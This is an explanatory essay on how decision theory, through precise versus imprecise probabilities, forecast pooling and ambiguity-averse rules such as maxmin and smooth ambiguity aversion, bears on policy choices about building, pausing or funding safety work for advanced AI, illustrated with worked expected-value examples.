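# AI catastrophe policy under precise and imprecise probabilities

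## The decisions, the disputed probability and how to compare rules

Advanced AI, meaning systems that would outperform people at most intellectual work, could bring large benefits, but many researchers think it could also cause a global catastrophe, even human extinction. Their estimates of how likely that is run from far below one in a thousand to near certainty. Governments and companies still have to decide whether to build such systems, whether to pause work on them, and how much to spend on making them safe. An old dispute in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, bears on how they should decide. Some theorists hold that a reasonable person always has a single probability to act on, however poor the evidence. Others hold that poor evidence warrants only a range of probabilities, or no number at all, and that choosing well then takes different rules.

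All three decisions seem to call for a probability of catastrophe. Building advanced AI could bring a large gain or a much larger loss, so whether to build it depends on the odds. A pause delays the gain to reduce the chance of the loss, but it can reduce that chance only slightly if it was already tiny. The value of a safety programme is the size of the loss multiplied by how much the programme reduces its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) lists who needs such estimates in practice: insurers who price catastrophic losses, AI firms weighing their own liabilities, and governments that may end up paying for the damage.

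Governments also have to set priorities among dangers. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments do not worry much about alien invasions. They also note that, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk from AI has such a high expected cost that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would lead governments to raise safety spending by orders of magnitude and consider stopping AI development. They see this as a reason to distrust the calculation, since they think no sound method supports the 1% figure.

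### Credence, expected value and ambiguity

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 30% in rain tomorrow has a credence of 70% in no rain. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $50 has an expected value of $5. Below, value measures how good an outcome is, whether or not it involves money, on a scale where 20 is twice as good as 10.

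*Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, uses "standard Bayesianism" for the view that a probability function can represent a person's credences, with one exact number, or precise credence, for every claim the person has considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the usual complaint against precise credences, using the example of the claim that the world's average temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. The evidence does not seem fine-grained enough to settle whether a person's credence in that claim should be 0.75 or 0.7497, and more careful thought would not obviously help.

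An imprecise credence replaces the single number with a set of probabilities and treats none of them as the correct one. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee in which each member has a full set of precise credences and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs. Some authors call the set a credal set and others call it a representor. The credal interval for a claim runs from the lowest probability in the set to the highest. A person with a credence of 10% to 30% in this sense has no underlying credence of, say, 17% that more introspection would reveal. Someone who did would have a precise credence that was hard to report, which has different consequences for choice.

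Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities apply. When the probabilities are known, as in roulette, economists call the situation risk. The contrast goes back to Frank Knight, and "Knightian uncertainty" is a common name for cases in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Writers on precaution such as Andy Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, use "ambiguity" differently, for disputes over how to frame the options and which outcomes, benefits or harms matter.

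### Ellsberg's urn

The standard illustration of ambiguity comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961). An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the player does not know. The player chooses among bets that pay $100 or nothing, depending on the color of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
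|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People very often choose red over black, but the same people choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Both times they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know.

No precise credences can produce that pattern in someone who maximises expected value. If the player's credences in red, black and yellow are *r*, *b* and *y*, preferring the bet on red to the bet on black requires *r* > *b*. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first inequality. Difficulty in reporting credences does not explain the choices either, because exact but hard-to-state credences would still have to satisfy both inequalities.

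With imprecise credences the choices make sense. Red has probability 1/3 under every member of the set, while black and yellow each have a credal interval from 0 to 2/3. A player who is wary of the low end of an interval will bet on red in one case and on "black or yellow" in the other. Economists call this ambiguity aversion: preferring options whose probabilities are known to otherwise similar options whose probabilities are not. (The two intervals leave something out. Black and yellow always add up to 2/3, so any member of the set that puts black near 0 puts yellow near 2/3. The full set records this and the intervals do not.)

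Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He mostly put hypothetical bets to economists and statisticians, then asked them to think again once they saw the conflict. A number of them kept to their choices, including Leonard Savage, whose own axioms of rational choice the pattern violates. Later experimenters have often found the same preferences, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some experiments in which they were rarer than the literature had assumed. It also reports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's deflationary reading, in which people learn from ordinary life that whoever offers a bet probably has an edge. A player who suspects a rigged urn can then make the choices Ellsberg observed while holding precise credences throughout. So the fact that many people treat unknown probabilities differently doesn't show whether they should.

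Ellsberg expected ambiguity well beyond urns, wherever information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, or where different people's expectations differ widely. One of his examples was the results of research and development. The chance of an AI catastrophe fits this description closely. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that most of the uncertainty about it comes from ignorance and little from randomness ("p(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI apocalypse). Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with only three faces seen, one with a star and two blank. The die could have from one to four stars, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Someone who extrapolates from the visible faces will answer 1/3, but a listener couldn't tell from that answer that half the die is unseen.

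A forecast of catastrophe has the same defect. On Lohn's account, a probability of 25% could come from an expert whose evidence bears on the whole question and splits one to three, or from an expert who is 99.6% ignorant and whose little evidence happens to split the same way. A policymaker would presumably want to know which kind of expert gave the forecast.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows where the dispute over probabilities matters for AI policy. Suppose that never building advanced AI is worth 0, building it safely is worth 10, and building it and suffering a catastrophe is worth minus 190. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if someone builds it. The expected value of building is then

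10 × (1 − *p*) − 190 × *p* = 10 − 200*p*.

This equals 0, the value of never building, when *p* is 5%. So 5% is the break-even probability, the probability of catastrophe at which two options have equal expected value. Building has the higher expected value only when *p* is below 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports two medians that can serve as values for *p*, 0.12% from a group sceptical about AI risk and 20% from a group concerned about it. The expected value of building is 9.76 at the sceptics' figure, nearly the full value of success, and −30 at the concerned group's. Two people who agree about every payoff and correctly maximise expected value could therefore still recommend opposite policies.

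The payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the value of advanced AI and the harm of a global catastrophe on one scale. Changing the payoffs changes the break-even probability, which equals the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the loss, here 10/200, or 5%. If the catastrophe were worth minus 19,990, the break-even would fall to 0.05%, below even the sceptics' estimate, and neither group would build. If it were worth only minus 30, the break-even would rise to 25% and both would build. Settling a dispute about *p* therefore sometimes would not change the decision, and people who agree about *p* may still choose differently because they value the outcomes differently.

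A catastrophe is 200 worse than building safely, so each percentage-point reduction in *p* adds 2 to the expected value of building. This gain can be weighed against the value lost by pausing or running a safety programme, if there is reason to think either would lower *p*.

The example simplifies by assuming a complete list of outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw one up for the most advanced AI, because nobody has yet imagined many of the possible harms. They call this "deep ambiguity" and consider it a worse problem than Knightian uncertainty. Grouping all the harms into a single outcome called "catastrophe" does not solve this problem, though it makes it harder to see.

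### When imprecision can change a choice

A person with imprecise credences often chooses the same way as a person with precise ones, because imprecision can change a choice between two options only if the credal interval contains their break-even probability.

This is because 10 − 200*p* falls steadily as *p* rises, so it crosses zero exactly once, at 5%. If a credal interval lies wholly on one side of 5%, building and never building rank in the same order under every probability in it. The choice is then the same whether the decision-maker picks one probability from the interval, uses the worst one or considers them all. This assumes that nobody will choose an option with the lower expected value under every probability in the set, which seems a minimal demand. Three intervals show how the test works.

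| Credal interval for catastrophe | Expected value of building, low end to high end | Contains 5%? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 9.8 to 8 | No | Build |
| 10% to 30% | −10 to −50 | No | Never build |
| 0.12% to 20% | 9.76 to −30 | Yes | Depends on the rule |

The width of an interval for *p* matters less to the decision than whether the interval contains the break-even probability. The interval from 10% to 30% settles the decision despite being twenty percentage points wide. An interval from 4% to 6% is only two points wide but leaves the decision open, because the expected value of building falls from plus 2 to minus 2 across it.

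The same arithmetic applies to Ellsberg's urn. Bets on black and red are equally good when the chance of black is 1/3, and the interval for black, from 0 to 2/3, contains 1/3. If the player learned that at least 40 of the 60 unknown balls were black, the interval would shrink to between 4/9 and 2/3. That is entirely above 1/3, so even the most ambiguity-averse player should bet on black.

When the interval contains the break-even probability, imprecision may change the choice, but it need not. Someone who holds the interval from 0.12% to 20% and decides by the worst case will refuse to build, as will someone with a precise credence of 20%. The ends of that interval are the medians of two groups who disagree. Their disagreement does not imply that a government should adopt the whole interval as its own credal interval, since one group might be wrong.

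### Four positions

The positions that people take on this problem differ in what they would do with an interval like 0.12% to 20%.

- **Act on a single best estimate.** Combine the available estimates and evidence into one probability of catastrophe, and choose whatever has the highest expected value under it.
- **Be cautious when probabilities are unclear.** Keep the whole interval and give extra weight to its bad end, for instance by the maxmin rule, which favours the option whose lowest expected value is highest; Ellsberg thought many people already lean this way, acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates.
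- **Accept that a wide interval leaves the choice open.** Where some probabilities in the set favour building and others favour never building, expected value permits either (the rule called maximality), a view congenial to opponents of always acting on a best guess such as DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*
- **Keep probabilities of catastrophe out of policy.** Governments, in the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, should look for measures that suit a range of possible estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

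## The case for acting on a single best estimate

People who favour a single best estimate usually start by pointing out that nobody can avoid choosing. A government that cannot make up its mind about advanced AI will still end up building it, letting others build it or trying to stop them. In *Knightian uncertainty*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares compares decisions to bets. He argues that people can sensibly refuse most bets offered by strangers, who probably know something they don't, but that they cannot refuse to make a decision, because doing nothing, stalling and gathering more information all have consequences too.

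In the running example, a government that builds acts as if it puts *p* at or below the break-even probability of 5%, and one that refuses acts as if it puts *p* at or above 5%. Either choice indicates only a side of the break-even probability, which does not show that the government has a precise credence. A government with a credence of 6% would refuse, and so would one with a credence of 90%.

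Soares also answers the objection that acting on best estimates is reckless. In his example, one ticket costs $1,000,000 and pays $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads, and a second ticket offers the same terms for tails. Soares would refuse either ticket alone but happily take both, since the pair earns $1 for certain. These choices are compatible with a precise credence of 50% in heads, because losing a million dollars hurts much more than winning a million helps. This kind of caution belongs in the values assigned to the outcomes. In the running example, the figure of minus 190 is supposed to include everything bad about a catastrophe. Someone who thinks it is too mild should change it, but also raising *p* would count the same fear twice.

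### Savage's axioms

Inferring a probability from a person's choices requires many choices that are consistent with each other. Bruno de Finetti treated belief as a summary of a person's attitudes to gambles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Savage turned a similar idea into a theorem in 1954.

Suppose an official can win a prize by betting either that Congress will pass an AI licensing law by 2030 or that a spinner will stop in the red part of a wheel. The official would rather bet on the law when red covers 1% of the wheel, and on the spinner when red covers 99%. If the official switches when red covers 30%, then the official's credence that the law will pass by 2030 is 30%.

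Savage's axioms guarantee that a switching point exists and that all such points form a consistent set of probabilities. Three of the axioms do most of the work:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- **The sure-thing principle.** If two options give the same result in some circumstance, what that result is makes no difference to which option the person prefers.

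Savage proved that anyone who satisfies these and a few more technical axioms chooses as if maximising expected value under exactly one probability function.

Ellsberg's players break Savage's sure-thing principle. Their second pair of bets is the first pair with $100 added to each bet if the ball is yellow, so under the principle their preference should stay the same.

People with imprecise credences usually reject completeness. They may find the law clearly the better bet when red covers less than 20% of the wheel, and the wheel clearly better when red covers more than 40%. Between those points, they may find neither bet better and yet not be indifferent. If the two bets were exactly tied, adding a dollar to the payoff of one would make it the better bet, but here the extra dollar wouldn't settle the matter. It is hard to persuade someone who reports this to accept completeness.

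Savage's theorem gives a reason to have some precise credence, but it doesn't determine which one. A sceptic who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.12% and a concerned forecaster who puts it at 20% can both satisfy every axiom, so trusting either number requires a separate argument.

### Numbers for unique events

Part of the case for acting on a single best estimate comes from forecasting. On 15 December 2021, after 100 people had given forecasts, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. By 28 January it was 45%. On 9 February Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine", and two days later the Metaculus estimate jumped to 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February.

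A single event can't show that 34% was the right number in December. Better evidence comes from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. They use precise credences and do significantly better than chance over many geopolitical questions, most of which concern events with no close precedent. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophe, so the argument depends on how far skill at geopolitical forecasting carries over to it.

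Stating probabilities as numbers also exposes contradictions that a word like "negligible" would hide, and this benefit doesn't depend on a track record. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. The same person sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if that happened. These three estimates are inconsistent. The cyberattack route alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total.

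### Dickens's defences and the charge of arbitrariness

The usual complaint about such numbers is that they are arbitrary. DiGiovanni makes this complaint in a series of essays on unawareness, the fact that many consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, and concludes that people who care impartially about the whole future often have no reason to prefer one action to another. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) invited critical replies to the series in June 2026, offering $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry. Michael Dickens, who writes about how to do the most good, replied with five defences of acting on a best guess. Dickens thinks people should act as if they could give a precise credence after enough thought, though they needn't write down a number for everything.

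One defence is that unawareness affects every decision. Nobody can list all the ways eating a sandwich might end in disaster, yet people eat sandwiches. The natural reply is that the verdict on the sandwich is the same however one fills in the missing details, much as every probability in a credal interval from 10% to 30% gives the same verdict in the running example. Dickens answers that no one has checked this, and that we can't put a limit on what our models leave out, even for sandwiches. This seems too strong, because people have eaten billions of sandwiches without disaster, which is evidence about the hazards nobody has thought of as well as the familiar ones. We have no comparable record for the long-term effects of AI policy.

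Dickens can accept that, because another defence is that predictability is a matter of degree. Dice are at one end, the far future is at the other, and geopolitics is in between. Geopolitical forecasters also work with incomplete lists of possibilities and make modelling choices that others could reasonably make differently. If that ruled out precise credences, it would rule them out in geopolitics, where they have worked. A defender of imprecision therefore has to explain where on this scale precision stops being reasonable, and why it stops there.

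Another defence is that a credence that looks arbitrary may reflect real information that its holder can't put into words. Mathematicians often sense correctly that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, and people learned from evidence before anyone had published Bayes' theorem. Dickens also hopes for a formal theory of reasoning under unawareness, perhaps building on logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to claims it has not yet proved or refuted. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, though, because they regularly find out whether their hunches were right, and nobody gets that feedback on hunches about human extinction.

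The last defence is that unknown considerations cancel out in expectation. Dickens imagines two hidden piles of objects. If you have no idea which is heavier, it is reasonable to think the expected difference in weight is zero, even though an exact tie would be surprising. If their owner then shows you a pebble from the left pile, that is some evidence the left pile is heavier, since a random draw is more likely to come from the pile with more in it.

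One of the competition's judges objected that the pebble is too informative. In the judge's version, a light wind blows a little dust from one pile to the other, and you already have conflicting and much stronger reasons about which is heavier. Relying on the dust makes sense only if those earlier reasons balance exactly, at a credence of 50%, and whether they do is the point in dispute. The judge is right. The pebble example shows that a precise credence of 50% is a coherent response to conflicting reasons, but not that it is the only one.

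Arbitrariness matters more in practice when the defensible estimates are far apart. In the running example, a person who can't say whether *p* is 4% or 6% has no principled way to choose, but also has little at stake. The problem is serious when the estimates that seem equally defensible run from 0.12% to 20%, because a mistaken decision could mean a loss of almost 10 in one direction or 30 in the other.

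### Elga's two bets

So far, a defender of imprecision can accept most of what the other side says and still decline to adopt a number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, set out to show that declining has a drawback. Elga starts from a case that seems to favour imprecision, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste looks silly, and an interval such as 10% to 80% looks about right.

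Let H be any claim to which you assign that interval. Someone offers you Bet A and, immediately after you accept or decline it, Bet B. You know in advance that you will be offered both, you learn nothing about H in between, and you care only about money.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at credence *x* in H | Worth accepting if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | 15 − 25*x* | *x* is below 60% |
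| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | 25*x* − 10 | *x* is above 40% |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 | 5 | always |

Bet A has positive expected value at any credence below 60%, and Bet B at any credence above 40%, so anyone with a precise credence will accept at least one. With the interval from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A runs from $12.50 down to −$5, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 up to $10. If you apply maximality to each bet separately, both are optional. You may therefore turn down Bet A and then Bet B, and end up with nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed you $5.

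Elga takes it as obvious that a perfectly rational agent would not turn down two bets that together guarantee a gain. A legislature could make the same mistake with two programmes, one that is worthwhile if AI proves dangerous and another that is worthwhile if it proves safe. It might reject each as too uncertain, even though passing both would guarantee a gain.

Elga then considers rules that would prevent the mistake. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the interval, 45%. You would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, but if the evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it can't justify that price either. Another rule would shrink your interval to 60–80% when you refuse Bet A, so that you would take Bet B. But refusing a bet gives you no evidence about whether H is true.

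A more promising idea is to refuse Bet A while planning to accept Bet B, and then stick to the plan. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Sally might be offered Bet B after refusing Bet A, or she might be offered it on its own. Her beliefs and everything she stands to win or lose are the same either way, so it is hard to see why she must accept in the first case but may refuse in the second. Elga concludes that no acceptable rule connects imprecise credences to action, and that perfect rationality requires precise ones.

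Defenders of imprecision have answered in several ways. Before Elga's paper, Isaac Levi had accepted the awkward result, writing that a rational person need not use the same probability in every decision. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) argues that the problem goes away if imprecise credences are a case of vagueness, like the vague boundary of "tall". *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

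The most successful reply uses the maxmin rule. Judged alone, each bet has a negative worst-case expected value, so it looks as though someone following the rule would refuse both. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule against Elga, and the defence turns on looking ahead. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the numbers:

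1. If you have accepted Bet A, adding Bet B gives you a certain 5, while refusing it leaves you with Bet A alone, whose worst case is −5. You will accept Bet B.
2. If you have refused Bet A, Bet B has a worst case of −7.5, while refusing it gives 0. You will refuse Bet B.
3. Knowing this in advance, you are really choosing between both bets, worth 5, and neither, worth 0. So you accept Bet A, and then Bet B.

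In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that the argument does not refute the maxmin rule, but objects that someone who follows the rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

Looking ahead works only for people who can predict their own later choices. Under maximality you can't, since accepting and rejecting Bet B are both permissible whatever you did about Bet A. Mahtani argues that this difficulty is general, because anyone with an imprecise credence will bet unstably, even under a rule like maxmin, and so can't count on predicting their later choices. She allows that defenders of imprecision may still have an answer, though not an easy one.

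Someone who favours maximality could instead apply it to whole plans. Taking both bets beats taking neither under every probability in the set, so maximality rules out refusing both. They would then have to reject Elga's claim about Sally and say that her earlier refusal does affect what she should do now. That is a drawback, but it seems a smaller one than having to hold an exact credence about the stranger's bag. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post from July 2026 that borrows Elga's title, still relies on his argument to dismiss the argument from unawareness.

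Elga's bets are therefore an argument against using a permissive rule to make decisions one at a time. They have little relevance to a single decision about whether to build advanced AI, because there is no later bet to combine it with.

### Why only the mean matters in a one-off choice

For a single decision, the defender of best estimates has a different point to make, about what people are doing when they report a range. Many would say that their probability of catastrophe is "somewhere between 0.12% and 20%" and, if pressed, would say how likely they think each part of the range is. That is a distribution over *p*, and for a one-off choice everything in it except the mean drops out. If E[*p*] stands for the mean, then

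E[10 − 200*p*] = 10 − 200 × E[*p*].

Suppose someone thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.12% or 20%. Building is worth 9.76 in the first case and −30 in the second, for an average of −10.12. Someone who is sure that *p* is 10.06% gets the same answer. However wide the distribution, the person should choose as if *p* were certain to equal the mean. The shape of the distribution can matter if the person could investigate before deciding, or take different precautions depending on whether the risk is low or high.

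This argument shows that wide error bars are not by themselves a reason to depart from expected value, because anyone willing to assign probabilities to the different values of *p* already has a best estimate. It does not apply to imprecise credences in the strict sense, because a person who holds one does not weight the different values and so has no mean.

### Pooling the estimates

The obvious source for a government's best estimate is other people's estimates. Combining several people's probabilities into one is called pooling, and there is more than one way to do it.

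The arithmetic mean of the two medians from the Forecasting Research Institute is (0.12% + 20%) / 2, or 10.06%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. The square root of their product is about 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 1.7%.

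| Pooling method | Pooled chance of catastrophe | Expected value of building | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 10.06% | −10.1 | Never build |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 6.6 | Build |

Two governments could start from the same pair of estimates and still do opposite things if they average them differently. Giving one group more weight doesn't remove the problem. Never building is the better choice once the concerned group gets more than about 25% of the weight under the arithmetic mean, but the threshold is about 71% under the geometric mean of odds.

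There are good arguments for the geometric mean of odds. In two large evaluations of past forecasts, it was more accurate than either the arithmetic mean or the median. Also, if everyone learns something that triples their odds, the pooled odds triple as well, so it doesn't matter whether the group pools before or after learning it. The order does matter with the arithmetic mean. In the running example, tripling both groups' odds multiplies the pooled odds by only about 2.5.

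The case against combining estimates by the geometric mean of odds is clearest with extreme numbers. Suppose two surveyors inspect a holiday flat. One puts the chance that it will collapse tonight at 50% and the other at 0.00000000001%. Nobody should sleep there, yet the geometric mean of odds gives a chance of roughly one in three million. If one surveyor is right and you can't tell which, the chance of collapse is about 25%, the arithmetic mean.

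*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean with a less extreme example, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and you have no idea whom to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. Although these are close, the break-even probability in the running example lies between them, so building would be worth −1 with the arithmetic mean and 3.5 with the geometric mean.

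A common compromise is to use the geometric mean of odds when each forecaster has taken everything into account, including the other forecasters' views, and the arithmetic mean when the estimates come from models that can't both be right. The two groups' estimates of AI risk could fit either case. The groups heard each other's arguments, which suggests the geometric mean, but their pictures of the world differ so much that at most one can be roughly correct, which suggests the arithmetic mean. The surveyors seem the closer analogy for a decision about catastrophe, but that is a judgement that doesn't follow from Savage's axioms.

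### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The dispute had already come up over AI in 2022, when the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes for essays that would change its estimates of AI risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%. The fund had said that a figure below 3% would be a major change to its views.

Bates used a six-step model, adapted from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, in which catastrophe happens only if every step does. Forty-two people gave a probability for each step. Bates then picked one answer per step at random, multiplied the six probabilities, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations.

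In a calculation like this, a low answer can lower the product more than a high answer can raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%. If four answers are 60% and a fifth is 10%, the product is 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% leaves it there. About half of the simulated products were below 3%, while a small share were very high. Bates summarised them by the geometric mean of odds and got 1.6%.

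The arithmetic mean of the same simulations is 9.65%. With the payoffs of the running example, building would be worth 6.8 using Bates's figure and −9.3 using the arithmetic mean.

Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* argued that 1.6% can't be the probability to act on. One pointed out that the essay gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7%, to the total risk. Another imagined a button that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, with a probability of winning that is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so pressing the button gains $5 on average. But the geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about 9%, and anyone who relied on it would not press the button. These objections seem decisive if the spread of simulated results describes a set of worlds we might be in, which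 is how Bates presented it.

Bates replied that the choice of average was a side issue and that the distribution was the real finding. Suppose an estate agent tells you that your house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder tells you that the chance is 50% if a man called Smith did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. You would now want to find out who did the wiring, which the 10% figure alone gave you no reason to do.

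The distribution matters over several years, even if you never learn which kind of house you have. If the 10% annual risk is an average over the two kinds, the chance of at least one fire in five years is about 22%, compared with 41% if every house has a 10% risk each year. But the chance of a fire this year is 10% either way, and someone deciding today whether to build advanced AI, with no chance to investigate the risk first, is in the same position as someone buying insurance for this year.

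Other commenters doubted the model more than the averaging. If AI could cause a catastrophe by several independent routes, a model in which every step must go wrong underestimates the risk, and sampling people's answers separately for each step makes the bias worse. One commenter guessed that the same survey using a model with many routes to catastrophe would have produced a much higher but equally untrustworthy number.

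## The case for caution when probabilities are unclear

Suppose two governments are deciding whether to build advanced AI. One has excellent evidence that the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%. The other has only the two groups' estimates. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is right and a 20% chance that the concerned group's estimate of 20% is right, which also gives a mean of 4.1%. If only the mean matters in a one-off choice, both governments should build, for an expected value of 1.8. Many economists and philosophers think the second government has a reason for caution that the first lacks, and have proposed several rules for acting on it.

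### Maxmin

The maxmin rule ignores the 80% and the 20% altogether and ranks options by their lowest expected value. If *C* is the credal set, the value of an option *a* is

V(*a*) = the minimum, over all *p* in *C*, of EV(*a*, *p*).

When *p* ranges from 0.12% to 20%, the expected value of building is lowest at 20%, where it is −30. Never building is worth 0 whatever *p* is, so the government doesn't build.

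Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave this rule the kind of foundation that Savage gave to expected value. They kept the standard axioms of completeness and transitivity but weakened independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option never changes their ranking. They required this only for a third option whose result is certain. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, by which someone who is indifferent between two options regards a mixture of them as at least as good as either.

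Ellsberg's urn shows why hedging between bets might be reasonable when their chances are unclear. A bet on black or a bet on yellow each has a chance of winning somewhere between 0 and 2/3. A player who tosses a fair coin to choose between them wins with a chance of exactly 1/3, however the 60 black and yellow balls are divided, so the coin removes the ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who satisfies their axioms chooses as if applying the maxmin rule to some set of probabilities.

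### Weighting the best case and minimising regret

Someone who finds maxmin too gloomy can give the best case some weight too. Under the rule associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, an option's value is

*w* × (lowest expected value) + (1 − *w*) × (highest expected value),

where *w* is the weight on the worst case. Building is then worth −30*w* + 9.76(1 − *w*), or 9.76 − 39.76*w*. That is positive only if *w* is less than about 25%.

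In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak uses a version of this rule to study donations. She counts people as ambiguity-averse if they give the worst case more than half the weight, and as ambiguity-seeking if they give it less. By this definition, a government would have to be strongly ambiguity-seeking to build in the running example. Even a neutral government would value building at −10.1.

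Minimax regret, which goes back to Savage, takes missed benefits into account in another way. An option's regret at a given probability is how far it falls short of the best option at that probability:

regret(*a*, *p*) = (highest expected value of any option at *p*) − EV(*a*, *p*).

The decision-maker chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Never building has its largest regret at 0.12%, where it means missing out on 9.76. Building has its largest regret at 20%, where it is 30 worse than not building. Since 9.76 is less than 30, the government again doesn't build.

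Maxmin and minimax regret lead to different choices if the upper estimate is 8%. The worst expected value of building is then −6, so a government following maxmin still refuses. But the largest regret is 6 for building and 9.76 for refusing, so a government minimising regret builds. With only these two options, minimising regret is equivalent to acting on the midpoint of the interval. If there is a third option, such as a pause, the cautious rules can favour surprising choices and sometimes oppose the pause.

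### Smooth ambiguity aversion

None of these rules uses the second government's opinion that the sceptics are probably right. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposes one that does. A draft of the paper describes a manager who hears different probabilities from different experts and has a view about how credible each expert is. The manager might think there is a 20% chance that a certain expert is the best informed, but trust that figure much less than a 20% chance in a lottery, and want to be more careful with it.

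The model works in two stages. The decision-maker first computes the expected value of an option under each probability, then transforms each expected value with a function φ and averages the results, using the weights given to the probabilities:

V(*a*) = the average of φ(EV(*a*, *p*)), weighted by how likely each *p* is to be right.

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected value. If φ bends downwards, low expected values count for more than high ones. Take φ(*x*) = −exp(−0.1*x*), with 20% weight on the concerned group's estimate:

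1. At 0.12%, building is worth 9.76, and φ(9.76) is −0.377.
2. At 20%, building is worth −30, and φ(−30) is −20.09.
3. The weighted average is 0.8 × (−0.377) + 0.2 × (−20.09), or −4.32.
4. The certain value *x* for which φ(*x*) = −4.32 is about −14.6.

The last figure is the certainty equivalent, the sure outcome the government would consider as good as building. It is well below 0, so the second government refuses to build, although its mean estimate is the same as the first government's. The earlier argument about means depended on the assumption that people should combine their uncertainty about *p* with *p* itself into a single probability. Klibanoff and colleagues drop that assumption, except when φ is a straight line.

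The answer depends on the number 0.1 in φ, which sets the strength of the aversion. At that strength, someone who thought an option equally likely to have an expected value of 10 or −10 would consider it as bad as a certain −4.3. The government would build if the number were below about 0.013. At 0.01, for example, the certainty equivalent of building would be 0.4. As the number rises without limit, the certainty equivalent approaches −30, the maxmin figure. Klibanoff and colleagues treat the strength of the aversion as a matter of taste, so their model does not settle how averse a government should be.

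Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji offer a reason to prefer their smooth model to maxmin. The set of probabilities in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem comes from a person's choices, so a wide set may mean that the person has poor evidence, dislikes ambiguity, or both. In the smooth model, the weights represent beliefs and φ represents the attitude to ambiguity. Two officials who disagree about building could use the model to find out whether they differ in their beliefs or in their attitudes to ambiguity.

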